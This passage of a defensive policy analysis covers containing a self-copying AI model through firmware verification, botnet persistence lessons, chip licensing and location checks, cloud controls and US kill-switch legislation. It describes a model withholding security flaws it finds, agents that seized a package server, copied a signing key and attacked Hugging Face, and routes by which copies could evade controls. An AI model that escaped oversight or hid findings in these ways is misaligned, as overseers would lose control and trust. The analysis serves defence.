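Proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as described. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs are about compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler, but they do depend on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. Earl Grey also has a RISC-V processor, but a root of trust doesn't run Linux, so its developers would need a different model of the environment its code runs in. The Ethereum Foundation's explanation of its own RISC-V proofs lists other things that people must trust, including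 the processor's specification, the tools that translate it for the prover, and any unproved assumptions.

Someone who physically disturbs a chip can make it behave differently from the model that a proof assumes. OpenTitan repeats some checks to catch such faults. These repeats are redundant in a model where the processor never makes a mistake, so a proof might even seem to justify deleting them. A proof about software also doesn't show that the factory built the intended circuit.

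A proof also cannot protect the signing keys. Even a perfectly verified root of trust will accept malicious firmware signed with the manufacturer's stolen key.

Despite these limits, roots of trust are good candidates for formal verification because they can be small. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the blogger astrangeattractor recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines. Caliptra's core firmware has about 37,000 lines. Binarly counted about 7.1 million in one laptop's start-up firmware, but it counted code reconstructed from the finished binary, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

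### Attackers, defenders and slow updates

Defenders have the advantage before manufacture because they can scan the code repeatedly, correct what they find and prove the most important properties, while attackers have no chips to attack. Suppose a design has ten flaws and each scan has a 50% chance of finding each one, which is roughly the rate at which Gemini 4 Argon found the known flaws. One scan would miss five flaws on average, while four independent scans would together miss 10 × 0.5^4, or about 0.6.

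Real scans do worse than this, because some flaws seem to be hard for a model to find on every attempt. Both Gemini models' scans missed the same ten of the 22 known flaws that Caliptra's maintainers had fixed without a formal advisory, and neither scan's final report included any of the seven missing safeguards. An attacker using the same models would also struggle to find these, but a better model might find them.

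Once machines are in use, delays in updating them favour attackers. Google found the EDK II flaw in May 2026, but the project didn't adopt a fix until 15 October. HPE's updated firmware, which owners then had to install, is dated 11 to 13 November. Updates for other servers were still arriving in December, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), and Anthropic expects the process to take months. Meanwhile, attackers can study the public fix to learn what the flaw was.

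Some machines never get fixes for known firmware flaws. Binarly (2024) found an almost six-year-old flaw in an Intel server product, and Intel replied that the product was too old for further updates. heise online's *AMI Aptio BIOS* describes an old flaw in start-up firmware that researchers rediscovered in 2025 because machines in use still had it. On Eclypsium's podcast, the hosts said that owners are reluctant to update partly because manufacturers often bundle a few security fixes with many other changes, any of which might break something.

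All this is evidence that attackers have an opportunity, not that they have used AI to exploit it. One of the podcast's hosts argued that AI may speed up finding flaws more than fixing them. In April 2026, when more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, Anthropic predicted that attackers might benefit more during a transition but that defenders would benefit more in the long run. Kleppmann expects AI to make formal verification routine. The long-run forecasts are plausible for new chips, but servers bought today may remain in use for years, and any flaws in their permanent code will remain too.

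A laboratory's best tool for finding flaws in a root of trust may be the model it wants to contain, and that model could report some flaws and withhold others. Scans by other models would reduce this risk. Asking the original model for a proof would also help, provided that people, or a system the model can't influence, decide what it has to prove.

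## Botnets: machines cleaned and infected again

A botnet is a group of hacked devices that one operator controls over the internet. Botnets provide the longest public record of software that spreads by itself and resists removal, and few of them have needed firmware implants to last. Usually, an owner cleans a device without fixing the flaw or changing the password that let the software in, and the device is soon infected again. A botnet can persist this way for years, even if it loses most of its devices within days.

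| Botnet | How it kept or regained devices | What ended or reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker (2008) | Started again with Windows and spread to unpatched machines | Defenders took over its control addresses; owners slowly cleaned or replaced machines |
| Mirai (2016) | Vanished at restart but returned within minutes | Restarts, new passwords and quarantine by internet providers |
| VPNFilter (2018) | One part survived a restart | The FBI took over a control address |
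| Mozi (2019) | Infected devices kept infecting others | A removal program shut down many copies, but the botnet survives |
| Cyclops Blink (2022) | Survived restarts and firmware updates | Removal tools, and an FBI operation against the control devices |
| KV botnet (2023) | Exploited routers that no longer received updates | The FBI deleted it remotely |
| BadBox 2.0 (2025) | Came installed on new devices | Google blocked its apps and sued its operators |
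| Kimwolf (2025) | Reached unprotected devices inside home networks | Patches, then seizure of its control servers |

### Conficker's million leftover machines

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just fixed. About a third of machines still lacked the fix in January 2009, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). Later versions also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords. The worm turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, and it ran each time Windows started.

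Each day, infected machines checked a new list of web addresses for instructions. In early 2009 a group of companies and researchers worked out the lists in advance and registered or blocked the addresses, which cut most of the machines off from the attackers. The attackers eventually abandoned the botnet. Six years later, nearly a million machines still had the worm.

Asghari and colleagues used the logs from those addresses to measure how quickly owners were cleaning their machines. In the median country, infections fell by 37% a year, so they took about 18 months to halve. Countries with national programmes for cleaning up botnets did no better than the rest. Some internet providers may have decided that a worm without an operator was not worth the cost of contacting customers. But a machine open to one worm is often open to others. About 15% of the machines in GameOver Zeus, a newer and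 more dangerous botnet, seemed to have Conficker too, although the overlap was 6% in a stricter day-by-day comparison.

Secure Boot would have done little against Conficker, because the worm ran as an ordinary Windows program. Reinstalling Windows would have removed it, but an old installation disk would also have restored the unpatched flaw.

Another Windows botnet, Sality, lasted even longer. It dated from 2003 or earlier, and US and European authorities disrupted it on 31 August 2026, according to *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026). Its machines passed instructions directly to one another, so there was no central server to seize. The operation cut off more than 15,000 infected computers. At its peak, the botnet gave its operator access to as many as a million, according to *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling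 1m devices* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

### Mirai and Mozi: infections that a restart removes

Mirai infected cameras, video recorders, routers and other cheap devices in 2016, mostly by trying default passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports that Mirai reached nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and later peaked at about 600,000. Its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. After someone published Mirai's source code, competing operators produced dozens of variants.

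The original Mirai stayed in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so a restart was enough to remove it (APNIC, *Preparing for the next large-scale IoT botnet attack*, 2021). For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues infected seven devices, including a camera, a printer and a router, and found that Mirai was no longer running on any of them after a restart. When the team reconnected the devices to the internet without changing their passwords, six caught Mirai again, after average times of between 2 and 47 minutes. The seventh, the camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it refused all logins for half an hour after each failed attempt.

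The average across the six devices was about 21 minutes. An owner who restarted such a device once a day would therefore keep it clean for less than 2% of the time.

The team followed 220 infected customers of a European internet provider. The provider quarantined some of them by restricting their connections and told them how to fix the problem. In the group that got the clearest instructions, 92% were clean within 14 days, compared with 74% of customers who heard nothing. Emails alone made no measurable difference. Of 97 customers in an earlier quarantine group, only 5 showed another infection in the following five months.

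Some customers had changed passwords or unplugged the device, which would explain part of this. But most of those who heard nothing also stayed clean, and Çetin and colleagues say they have no satisfactory explanation. So there is good evidence that an exposed device with its old password is reinfected with Mirai within minutes, but much weaker evidence that this happens to most devices in people's homes.

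Mozi, which appeared in 2019, infects similar devices. Each infected device stores the malware and passes it on, so the botnet needs no central server. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its own creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out a program that replaced Mozi on infected devices and then became inactive. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, still counted about 12,500 infected hosts a day in 2025, which is within the range earlier researchers had reported before the takedown. Observers had widely described the takedown as complete.

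Nobody seems to be running the Mozi botnet any more. Mohammed and colleagues saw no new versions or instructions during their study, and the newest flaw that Mozi exploits dates from 2022. A typical infection lasts about ten hours, yet the number of infected machines hardly changes.

### Routers and firewalls

Malware on routers and firewalls has sometimes been harder to remove. VPNFilter infected more than half a million routers before Cisco and the FBI identified and disrupted it in 2018, according to Kudelski Security's *Cyclops Blink Malware Targeting WatchGuard Firewalls* (2022). The US and British governments attribute it to Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group. Restarting a router removed the more harmful parts of VPNFilter, but a small first part survived and could download them again. The FBI took over a web address used for these downloads, which made it harder for the harmful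 parts to return, and then advised owners around the world to restart their routers.

Sandworm's replacement for VPNFilter, Cyclops Blink, was more durable. It "persists on reboot and throughout the legitimate firmware update process", according to CISA's *New Sandworm Malware Cyclops Blink Replaces VPNFilter*. The British authorities found that its developers had exploited a weakness in how WatchGuard firewalls checked firmware updates, so an owner who installed a genuine update would have kept the malware. WatchGuard's *Important Detection and Remediation Actions for Cyclops Blink State-Sponsored Botnet* directs owners to a four-step plan for finding and removing it. In March 2022 the FBI deleted the malware from the firewalls that Sandworm was using to control the rest of the botnet.

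Of the botnets described here, Cyclops Blink is the clearest case for firmware signing. A sound signature check on hardware that the malware could not alter should have rejected the modified firmware.

In December 2020, the security companies Eclypsium and Advanced Intelligence reported that TrickBot, a criminal botnet of Windows PCs that often helped to spread ransomware, had a new module that checked whether a PC's firmware was protected against changes. The module also contained code that could alter or erase firmware, but the companies had seen it only make the check. This is evidence that the operators were looking for unprotected machines, but not that they had installed any implants. The defence was to turn on the write protection that most PCs already had.

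The KV botnet consisted mainly of old Cisco and Netgear routers that no longer received security updates. Chinese state hackers used them to hide where their attacks came from. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted the malware from hundreds of routers in the United States and blocked their communication with the rest of the botnet, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*.

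These blocks lasted only until the router was restarted. Restarting is good advice against Mirai, but on a KV router it would have removed the FBI's protection and left the router open to reinfection. The FBI could not repair the underlying flaws, because the makers had stopped issuing updates. It urged owners to replace the routers.

### Devices infected before sale

An owner can't restore a device to a clean state if it came with malware installed. BadBox 2.0 came preinstalled on cheap televisions and other devices that ran an open version of Android without Google's security protections. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) puts the number of infected devices at more than 10 million. HUMAN, a security company that worked with Google on the case, had suggested more than 1 million, according to PC Gamer. Google blocked apps associated with the botnet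 and sued its unnamed operators in July 2025.

A similar botnet, XCPE, became public in November 2026. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that Google concluded a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had deliberately included the malware in more than 1.3 million TV boxes. The botnet let strangers rent the owners' internet connections, which helps hide where traffic comes from. Google took legal action against the domains and servers that controlled the botnet, and estimated that this would also cut off at least 10 million other compromised devices.

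The malware loaded the first time a buyer started a new box, so a factory reset would probably have brought it back. Secure boot would be little help, since it normally checks a device's software against the manufacturer's own keys, and a manufacturer that wants to include malware can sign it.

### The largest botnets of 2025 and 2026

Kimwolf grew out of an older botnet, Aisuru, in late 2025. Researchers at the Chinese company QiAnXin counted more than 1.8 million infected devices that December, according to ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025). Kimwolf exploited a flaw in services that rent out home internet connections, which let it reach other devices on the same home networks. Many of these devices had no login protection. Kimwolf would infect a vulnerable TV box within minutes of it being plugged in, according to research by the company Synthient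 quoted in Security Boulevard's *What’s On the Tube Or Rather in the Tube*.

Synthient published the flaw in January 2026. Krebs on Security reports that dozens of the rental services then fixed it, which helped break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces. But other botnets soon copied Kimwolf's methods and competed for the same devices, according to a March report by Krebs on Security (2026).

On 19 March 2026, US, Canadian and German authorities acted against the botnets Kimwolf, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad, seizing domains and servers that controlled them. Together, the four had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Such counts are rough, and Akamai, which helped with the operation, gives a range of 1 to 4 million for Aisuru and Kimwolf. In May, Canadian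 police arrested a man accused of running Kimwolf, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Seizing a control server stops attacks quickly but does not fix the infected devices, so another attacker can still break in the same way, as with Conficker.

### A simple model of infection and cleaning

A standard equation from the study of infectious diseases describes how spread and cleaning work against each other:

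dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

- N is the number of machines that can catch the infection.
- I is the number infected at a given time, and t is time in days, so dI/dt is the change in infections per day.
- β (beta) is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per day if all the others were vulnerable and clean.
- γ (gamma) is the rate at which owners clean infected machines. At a γ of 0.1, they clean about 10% of them a day.

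The factor 1 − I/N is the share of machines still clean. It shrinks as the infection spreads, because more and more attempts reach machines that already have the infection. The number of infections settles where new infections equal cleanings, which happens when:

I/N = 1 − γ/β

Suppose a network has 1,000 vulnerable machines and β is 0.5. If γ is 0.1, the infection settles at 80% of them. Each day the 800 infected machines infect 0.5 × 800 × 0.2 = 80 more, and administrators clean 0.1 × 800 = 80. If γ rises to 0.4, the infected share falls to 20%. Administrators still clean 80 machines a day, but each infection now lasts two and a half days on average instead of ten. If γ is above 0.5, administrators clean machines faster than the infection can spread, and the infection dies out.

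Mozi seems to be in this kind of balance. Its infections typically last ten hours, but a few last much longer, which raises the average to about two days. To keep 12,500 devices infected, it would need around 6,000 new infections a day. Many of these are probably on devices that had Mozi before.

Secure boot and protected firmware can raise γ by ensuring that a restart or reinstallation removes the malware. Suppose administrators reinstall 40% of infected machines a day, but three-quarters of these attempts fail because a bootkit or firmware implant restores the malware. The effective γ is then 0.1, and 80% of machines stay infected. If every reinstallation works, the share falls to 20%. Most of the botnets described above did not hide beneath the operating system, so these defences would have raised γ only slightly against them.

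Patches and better passwords reduce β by making more infection attempts fail. If infected machines attack targets at random, owners would have to protect more than 80% of the machines to end the infection when γ is 0.1, but just over 20% when γ is 0.4. A defender who can reinstall machines quickly and reliably can therefore tolerate many more unpatched ones.

### What the equation leaves out

The values of β and γ in the example are invented, and real values do not stay constant. In the study by Çetin and colleagues, half of the infections among customers who received no warning ended within 66 hours. If owners had kept cleaning devices at that rate, about 97% would have been clean after 14 days, but only 74% were. Evidently some devices are cleaned quickly while others stay infected for a long time. In the provider's business network, the median infection lasted 198 hours, perhaps because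 companies restart their equipment less often.

The problem gets worse over several years. Asghari and colleagues tried standard epidemic models on Conficker and decided against them, partly because the models assume constant rates, which is unrealistic over six years. One common model also assumes that a cleaned machine can't be infected again, although reinfection was a serious problem for some companies. The equation above allows reinfection.

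The equation also treats N as fixed. In September 2025, Mozi infections at one internet provider in Pakistan rose from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that someone had connected a batch of old, vulnerable devices.

Devices infected before sale don't fit the equation, because they don't catch the malware from one another. If a manufacturer sold 1,000 infected boxes a day and each stayed in use for three years, the number of infected boxes in use would eventually reach about 1.1 million even if β were zero. The equation also doesn't distinguish an infected machine that an attacker controls from one that defenders have cut off, so seizing a control server would not reduce the number of infections it gives.

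### How far the comparison with AI holds

A working copy of an AI model needs far more from a machine than a botnet does. Mirai ran on cameras and TV boxes that could not run a large model. The smaller Qwen model in Palisade Research's experiment takes up 54 gigabytes and needed a data-centre GPU. If Mirai had been that large, spreading to its first 65,000 devices in 20 hours would have required sending about 3.5 million gigabytes, an average of 390 gigabits per second.

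The need for accelerators and large transfers is well established, and it makes N, the number of machines a model could infect, much smaller than for Mirai. It is reasonable to infer that defenders would notice the transfers, but there is less evidence for this. Heavy traffic led OpenAI to take its package server offline in July 2026, but only after agents had controlled it for more than a week. A company that monitors outbound traffic would probably notice 54 gigabytes going to an unfamiliar address, and the owner of an expensive GPU has more reason to check on it than the owner of a TV box has. But servers restart less often than home devices, so a copy that existed only in memory could last longer.

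A harness that calls a model hosted elsewhere needs neither accelerators nor large transfers. It can be a small program that a cheap device might be able to run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used this arrangement. It has the same weakness as a botnet with a central server: when the company hosting the model stops running it, every harness that depends on it stops working, as happened when OpenAI ended its evaluation.

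Like the designers of Mozi and Sality, a model might try to avoid this weakness by having each harness switch to another provider, or to a copy of an open model on a rented server. It could also make its requests harder to trace by renting home internet connections from services like those XCPE supplied. Both are plausible, since criminals already buy such services, but the agents in the July 2026 incident did neither.

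The largest difference may be that a capable model can look for new ways to infect machines. Mozi has kept using the same old flaws, and Kimwolf shrank when companies fixed the one it relied on. Suppose 100 machines on a large network are infected, γ is 0.1, and a patch reduces β from 0.5 to 0.05. After 30 days, about 22 machines are still infected. If the attacker then finds a new flaw that raises β back to 0.5, the number of infected machines returns to 100 in less than four days.

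Fast cleaning is therefore more valuable against an attacker that adapts. With γ at 0.4, the same patch would almost certainly clear every machine within the 30 days, so no infected machine would be left to exploit the new flaw. Secure boot could help with the cleaning if the attacker had hidden code beneath the operating system. But a model still running elsewhere can use the new flaw to start infecting machines again.

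The evidence that AI agents adapt in this way comes from a few cases, such as OpenAI's agents finding other weaknesses after staff had rebuilt the package server. They did this on one company's systems, where OpenAI kept starting new agents. It is still speculation that a model could keep finding new flaws fast enough to stay on thousands of machines while their owners patched and cleaned them. Human attackers have done something similar, but it took several competing groups. Other botnets were using Kimwolf's methods within about two months of the fix for it.

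## Chip-level controls on computers the developer does not own

When a model copies itself to a hacked, rented or bought machine, its developer does not control that machine's start-up policy, keys or network, but the chip's manufacturer might. Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways for a manufacturer or a government to restrict AI chips after they are sold. Most of these proposals are meant to stop smuggling or verify international agreements, so they were written with companies and countries in mind rather than runaway models.

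Whether such a control could stop a copied model depends on what it can recognise.

| Control | What it identifies | What happens on refusal | Effect on a copied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A chip, usually its owner, and sometimes an amount of computing | The chip slows down or stops | None while the machine's owner keeps getting licences |
| Location verification | A chip and roughly where it is | Somebody investigates | None if the machine is where it should be |
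| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Whatever the agreed rules cover | The chip blocks the work | Depends on the rules |
| Approved workloads only | A type of work, a program or, in the strictest version, a model | The chip won't run it | Could block stolen private weights, but not an approved open model |
| Checks by cloud companies | A customer | The company closes the account or switches off the machine | Stops a copy on a rented machine, if the company knows about it |

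### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, an accelerator works at full speed only while it has a valid licence. It can check the licence without being connected to the organisation that issued it. In outline:

1. Each chip has its own identity, and its firmware contains the licensor's public key.
2. The owner asks for a licence for a particular chip.
3. If the licensor agrees, it uses its private key to sign a licence that lets the chip run for a set time or perform a set number of calculations.
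4. The firmware checks the signature and keeps count. When the licence runs out, the firmware slows or stops the chip until the owner supplies a new one.

In *Part II*, the technical volume of a report on hardware controls, Petrie and Aarne (2025) say that new firmware might be able to make existing accelerators require a renewable licence, issued by the manufacturer or a regulator. Before renewing the licence, the issuer could ask for evidence of how the owner has used the chip. Firmware is quick to deploy, but it relies on the chip's existing protections, and Petrie and Aarne warn that physical attacks can make some chips accept unsigned firmware.

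A licence covers the chip, whatever model is running on it, so a copied model on a hacked server would run under the owner's licence. If defenders found the copy, the licensor could refuse the next renewal, but with 30-day licences the copy would keep running for another 15 days on average. Defenders who know which machine the copy is on can usually get the owner to switch it off the same day. Licensing is more useful when the owner won't cooperate, for example because the owner is an accomplice who bought the machine for the model.

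A limit on the number of operations a chip may perform would rarely affect a copy either. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a model with 27 billion weights that writes 50 tokens a second performs about 2.7 trillion operations a second. EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as Gomes (2026) explains in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. A regulator that wanted to prevent training runs above that level might allow each chip in a 10,000-chip cluster 10^21 operations. One copy on one chip could run for almost 12 years on that allowance.

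### Location verification

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering messages quickly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe servers around the world that measure how long a chip takes to respond. The chip signs its replies with a private key that should never leave it. The time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

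Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. The main weakness is that anyone who extracted the chip's private key could fake its location.

A failed location check suggests that someone has moved or smuggled the chip, but it does not stop the chip from working. A hacked GPU server would normally pass, because it would be where its owner said it was. The checks could help against a copy of an AI system running on smuggled chips, and a register of chips and owners might help investigators trace a suspicious machine. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, without new technology.

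### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which would let a chip enforce rules that people can change later. The two main parts are a "guarantee processor", which monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against the rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the guarantee processor and the accelerator from tampering. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can block it. If someone tries to break in, the enclosure can permanently disable the accelerator.

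The processor could accept a change to the rules only if enough parties on a list had approved it, so no single organisation would need to hold the key. The list might include two rival governments and the chip's owner.

Petrie and Aarne's detailed example is a rule that counts the calculations in a training run across many accelerators. It measures only the amount of computing, so, like a licence with a generous allowance, it would miss a copied model. But the parties could write other rules, including ones that recognise particular models, and add them after an escape. This flexibility is the proposal's main advantage for containing a rogue copy, although nobody has shown that such a rule would work.

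Chip-level controls would take years to reach enough machines. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the hardware into all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Adding parts to existing machines, such as a replacement network card, would be faster. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version could be ready to retrofit in less than two years.

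A copied model can run on much older hardware than a frontier developer needs. Palisade Research's experiment, for example, used a GPU from 2020. Unmodified chips could therefore run copies long after laboratories stop training on them.

### Chips that run only approved workloads

Scher and Thiergart recommend developing chips that can do only certain kinds of AI work, for example answering users' questions but not training models. They also describe a simpler way to get a similar result, by connecting perhaps 128 chips closely to one another but making the group's connection to everything else too slow for a big training run. Neither measure would stop a copied model from running, because the chips could still run models, but both would make it harder for the copy to train a successor.

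A stricter chip could run only signed programs, as the SL5 draft proposes for weight enclaves. But approved software for running models could still load a stolen model, as it could on servers with allow-listing.

To recognise a particular model, the chip would have to hash the weights before using them. Blocking the hashes of known stolen models would be almost useless, because changing a single weight produces a different hash. Accepting only approved hashes would work much better. Chips the laboratory did not own would then refuse its private weights and any altered version of them.

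Deciding what to approve is difficult. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. A list of their hashes, at 32 bytes each, would be only about 64 megabytes, but somebody would have to approve every model, and every researcher who adjusted one would need permission to run the result. Gomes suggests a milder rule that limits the computing available to unapproved work. This would let hobbyists run small models freely, but it would not stop copies of small models from running.

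An approved list also does not stop a rogue copy of an approved model. Qwen's weights are public and popular, so they would probably be on any realistic list, and the copies in Palisade's experiment would have passed the check.

### Machines that the controls would miss

Chips already in use would need new firmware, which Petrie and Aarne say would probably require substantial help from the chip designers. Owners would also have to install it, and many are slow to install even updates that protect them, let alone one that only restricts what they can do. An unrepairable flaw in a chip's permanent code could exempt every chip of that design from the controls.

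Controls on data-centre chips would also miss consumer GPUs. Compressed to half a byte per weight, the smaller Qwen model takes up 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Gomes notes that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models at home, where no cloud company can monitor them. A three-trillion-weight model would need more than 60 such cards even when compressed, so the controls would hinder the largest models more than small ones. Licensing gaming cards as well would bring millions of ordinary people into the scheme.

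Controls designed in the United States would not cover chips from foreign makers such as Huawei unless their governments agreed. Smuggling also creates gaps. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. He argues that restrictions alone push people towards unsupervised machines and foreign suppliers, and proposes an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Such a body would be a sensible answer to the problem of foreign makers, but the United States and China would have to agree on which operations a chip may block.

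### What cloud companies can do

Rented machines are much easier to deal with because the cloud company still controls them. It can check who a customer is before providing a server and can switch the server off later. A rented server already works like a chip with a short licence, since it stops when the customer stops paying.

The models AISI tested in 2025 had trouble passing companies' identity checks. A human accomplice would pass them more easily, and a model that had stolen a customer's account might not face them at all. If a trusted execution environment hides the model, the cloud company has to rely on a warning from someone else or on outward signs, such as unusual network traffic or an account that suddenly rents expensive GPUs.

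Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. An arrangement among a handful of American companies could therefore make it hard for a model to run thousands of copies. The model could still run a few copies, because 30 countries have public cloud regions with GPUs and a small model needs only one machine.

### RAND's options for a model spread across the internet

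*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers a much worse situation, in which a catastrophically dangerous AI is spreading around the world. It examines only measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, which excludes local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. It mentions hardware-based options only as a subject for future work.

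Nuclear weapons detonated at high altitude produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 detonations. Even then, the effect on computers is highly uncertain, because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it tenfold, and data centres may be similarly shielded. The pulses could also badly damage power grids, which might harm people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

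Shutting down the internet could slow further copying of an AI and stop the copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers disrupting the systems that direct traffic and look up web addresses, and physically disconnecting networks. The United States has some influence over the address system because nine of the 12 organisations that run the system's central servers are based there. But other computers also store the address records, and a capable AI could do without them. Complete physical disconnection is impossible on any useful timescale because the internet has so many alternative routes. A shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services, and people would have to remove the existing copies of the AI without using the internet to coordinate.

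Defenders could use other AI systems against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread between computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter/killer AI could have whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI had to search for machines, which might be a decisive advantage. However, the restrictions needed to keep the hunter/killer AI under human control might make it too weak to win. Vermeer thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative.

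He concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, so preventing that spread is essential, and governments should plan a joint response in advance. The study makes a good case for this in that extreme scenario, but it is less informative about a few hundred copies on rented servers, where the obvious response would be the local measures it leaves out.

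If most accelerators needed licences to run, refusing all renewals would be another global option. It would be far less destructive than a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, but it would also stop the accelerators used by hospitals, businesses and the defenders themselves. Copies of the AI on chips that did not need licences would keep running.

### The dispute over remote disabling

In August 2025, Nvidia argued that a remote kill switch in a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. Some people had compared the idea to remotely wiping a lost phone, but Nvidia replied that the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature. A chip's owner would not control the kill switch, which is why it might work against an accomplice, who would never choose to use one.

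The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends the security objection to location checks, which only report where a chip is. The objection is weaker here because a flaw in a reporting feature would not necessarily let anyone switch off the chip, but it still applies because any added firmware can contain mistakes.

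Licensing would also create a new central point of failure. A thief with the licensor's private key could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who disabled the licensor could stop renewals. The thief might be an AI agent, since OpenAI's agents copied a signing key in July 2026. Longer licences limit the damage from an outage but delay any deliberate shutdown. If renewals are spread evenly and owners renew at the last moment, a week-long outage would stop about 23% of chips with 30-day licences but only about 2% of chips with one-year licences. But with a one-year licence, a rogue copy could run for another six months on average before the licence expired.

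A government that controlled the key could use it against foreign rivals or domestic critics. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose making the design open source, letting outsiders check it for hidden controls, and requiring several parties to approve any change. This would substantially protect against one government acting alone, though not against several acting together. The approval requirement would also slow the response to an escaped model, because the parties would have to agree on an emergency rule while the model was spreading.

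Scher and Thiergart respond to privacy concerns by saying that location checks can reveal only a chip's general area. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to check the rules automatically, so that auditors do not need to see a developer's model or data. Both replies are more convincing for large data centres than for home computers, where even a rough location and a record of use would be personal information.

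### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been considering a much narrower control. The House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) is the companion bill. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, chipmakers would also have to report possible diversions to restricted buyers, and the Commerce Department would study further methods.

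Meeting the location requirement may not involve the chip. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 revision, would accept signals between the chip and a trusted server, but also regular on-site audits or, under certain conditions, a US-headquartered company's certification that all the chips are accounted for.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so this is weak evidence of the company's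 position, but the timing method itself is fairly simple.

In November 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip security bills that Congress might include in its annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, but Congress had not yet published the package. If it passes, the Act will help find smuggled chips but will have almost no effect on a model running on a hacked server.

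### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, deals with AI models directly and would not require a switch in any chip. As introduced, it covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would apply to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

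These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would have 15 days to report serious incidents, including a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but this would not suspend the order. It could also go to court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

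The sponsors' announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), says the Secretary could act against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill, however, the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI might have argued that this exclusion covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an evaluation, although the attack itself took place outside the test environment. The drafters were presumably not thinking of that case, because the text is dated 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut off the agents.

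A shutdown order would have worked in July 2026 because the models were running on OpenAI's computers. It would be much less useful against a copy running elsewhere. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the same problem. The bill would not normally cover the owner of a hacked server or a company that only rents out GPUs, unless the Secretary widened its definition of who is covered.

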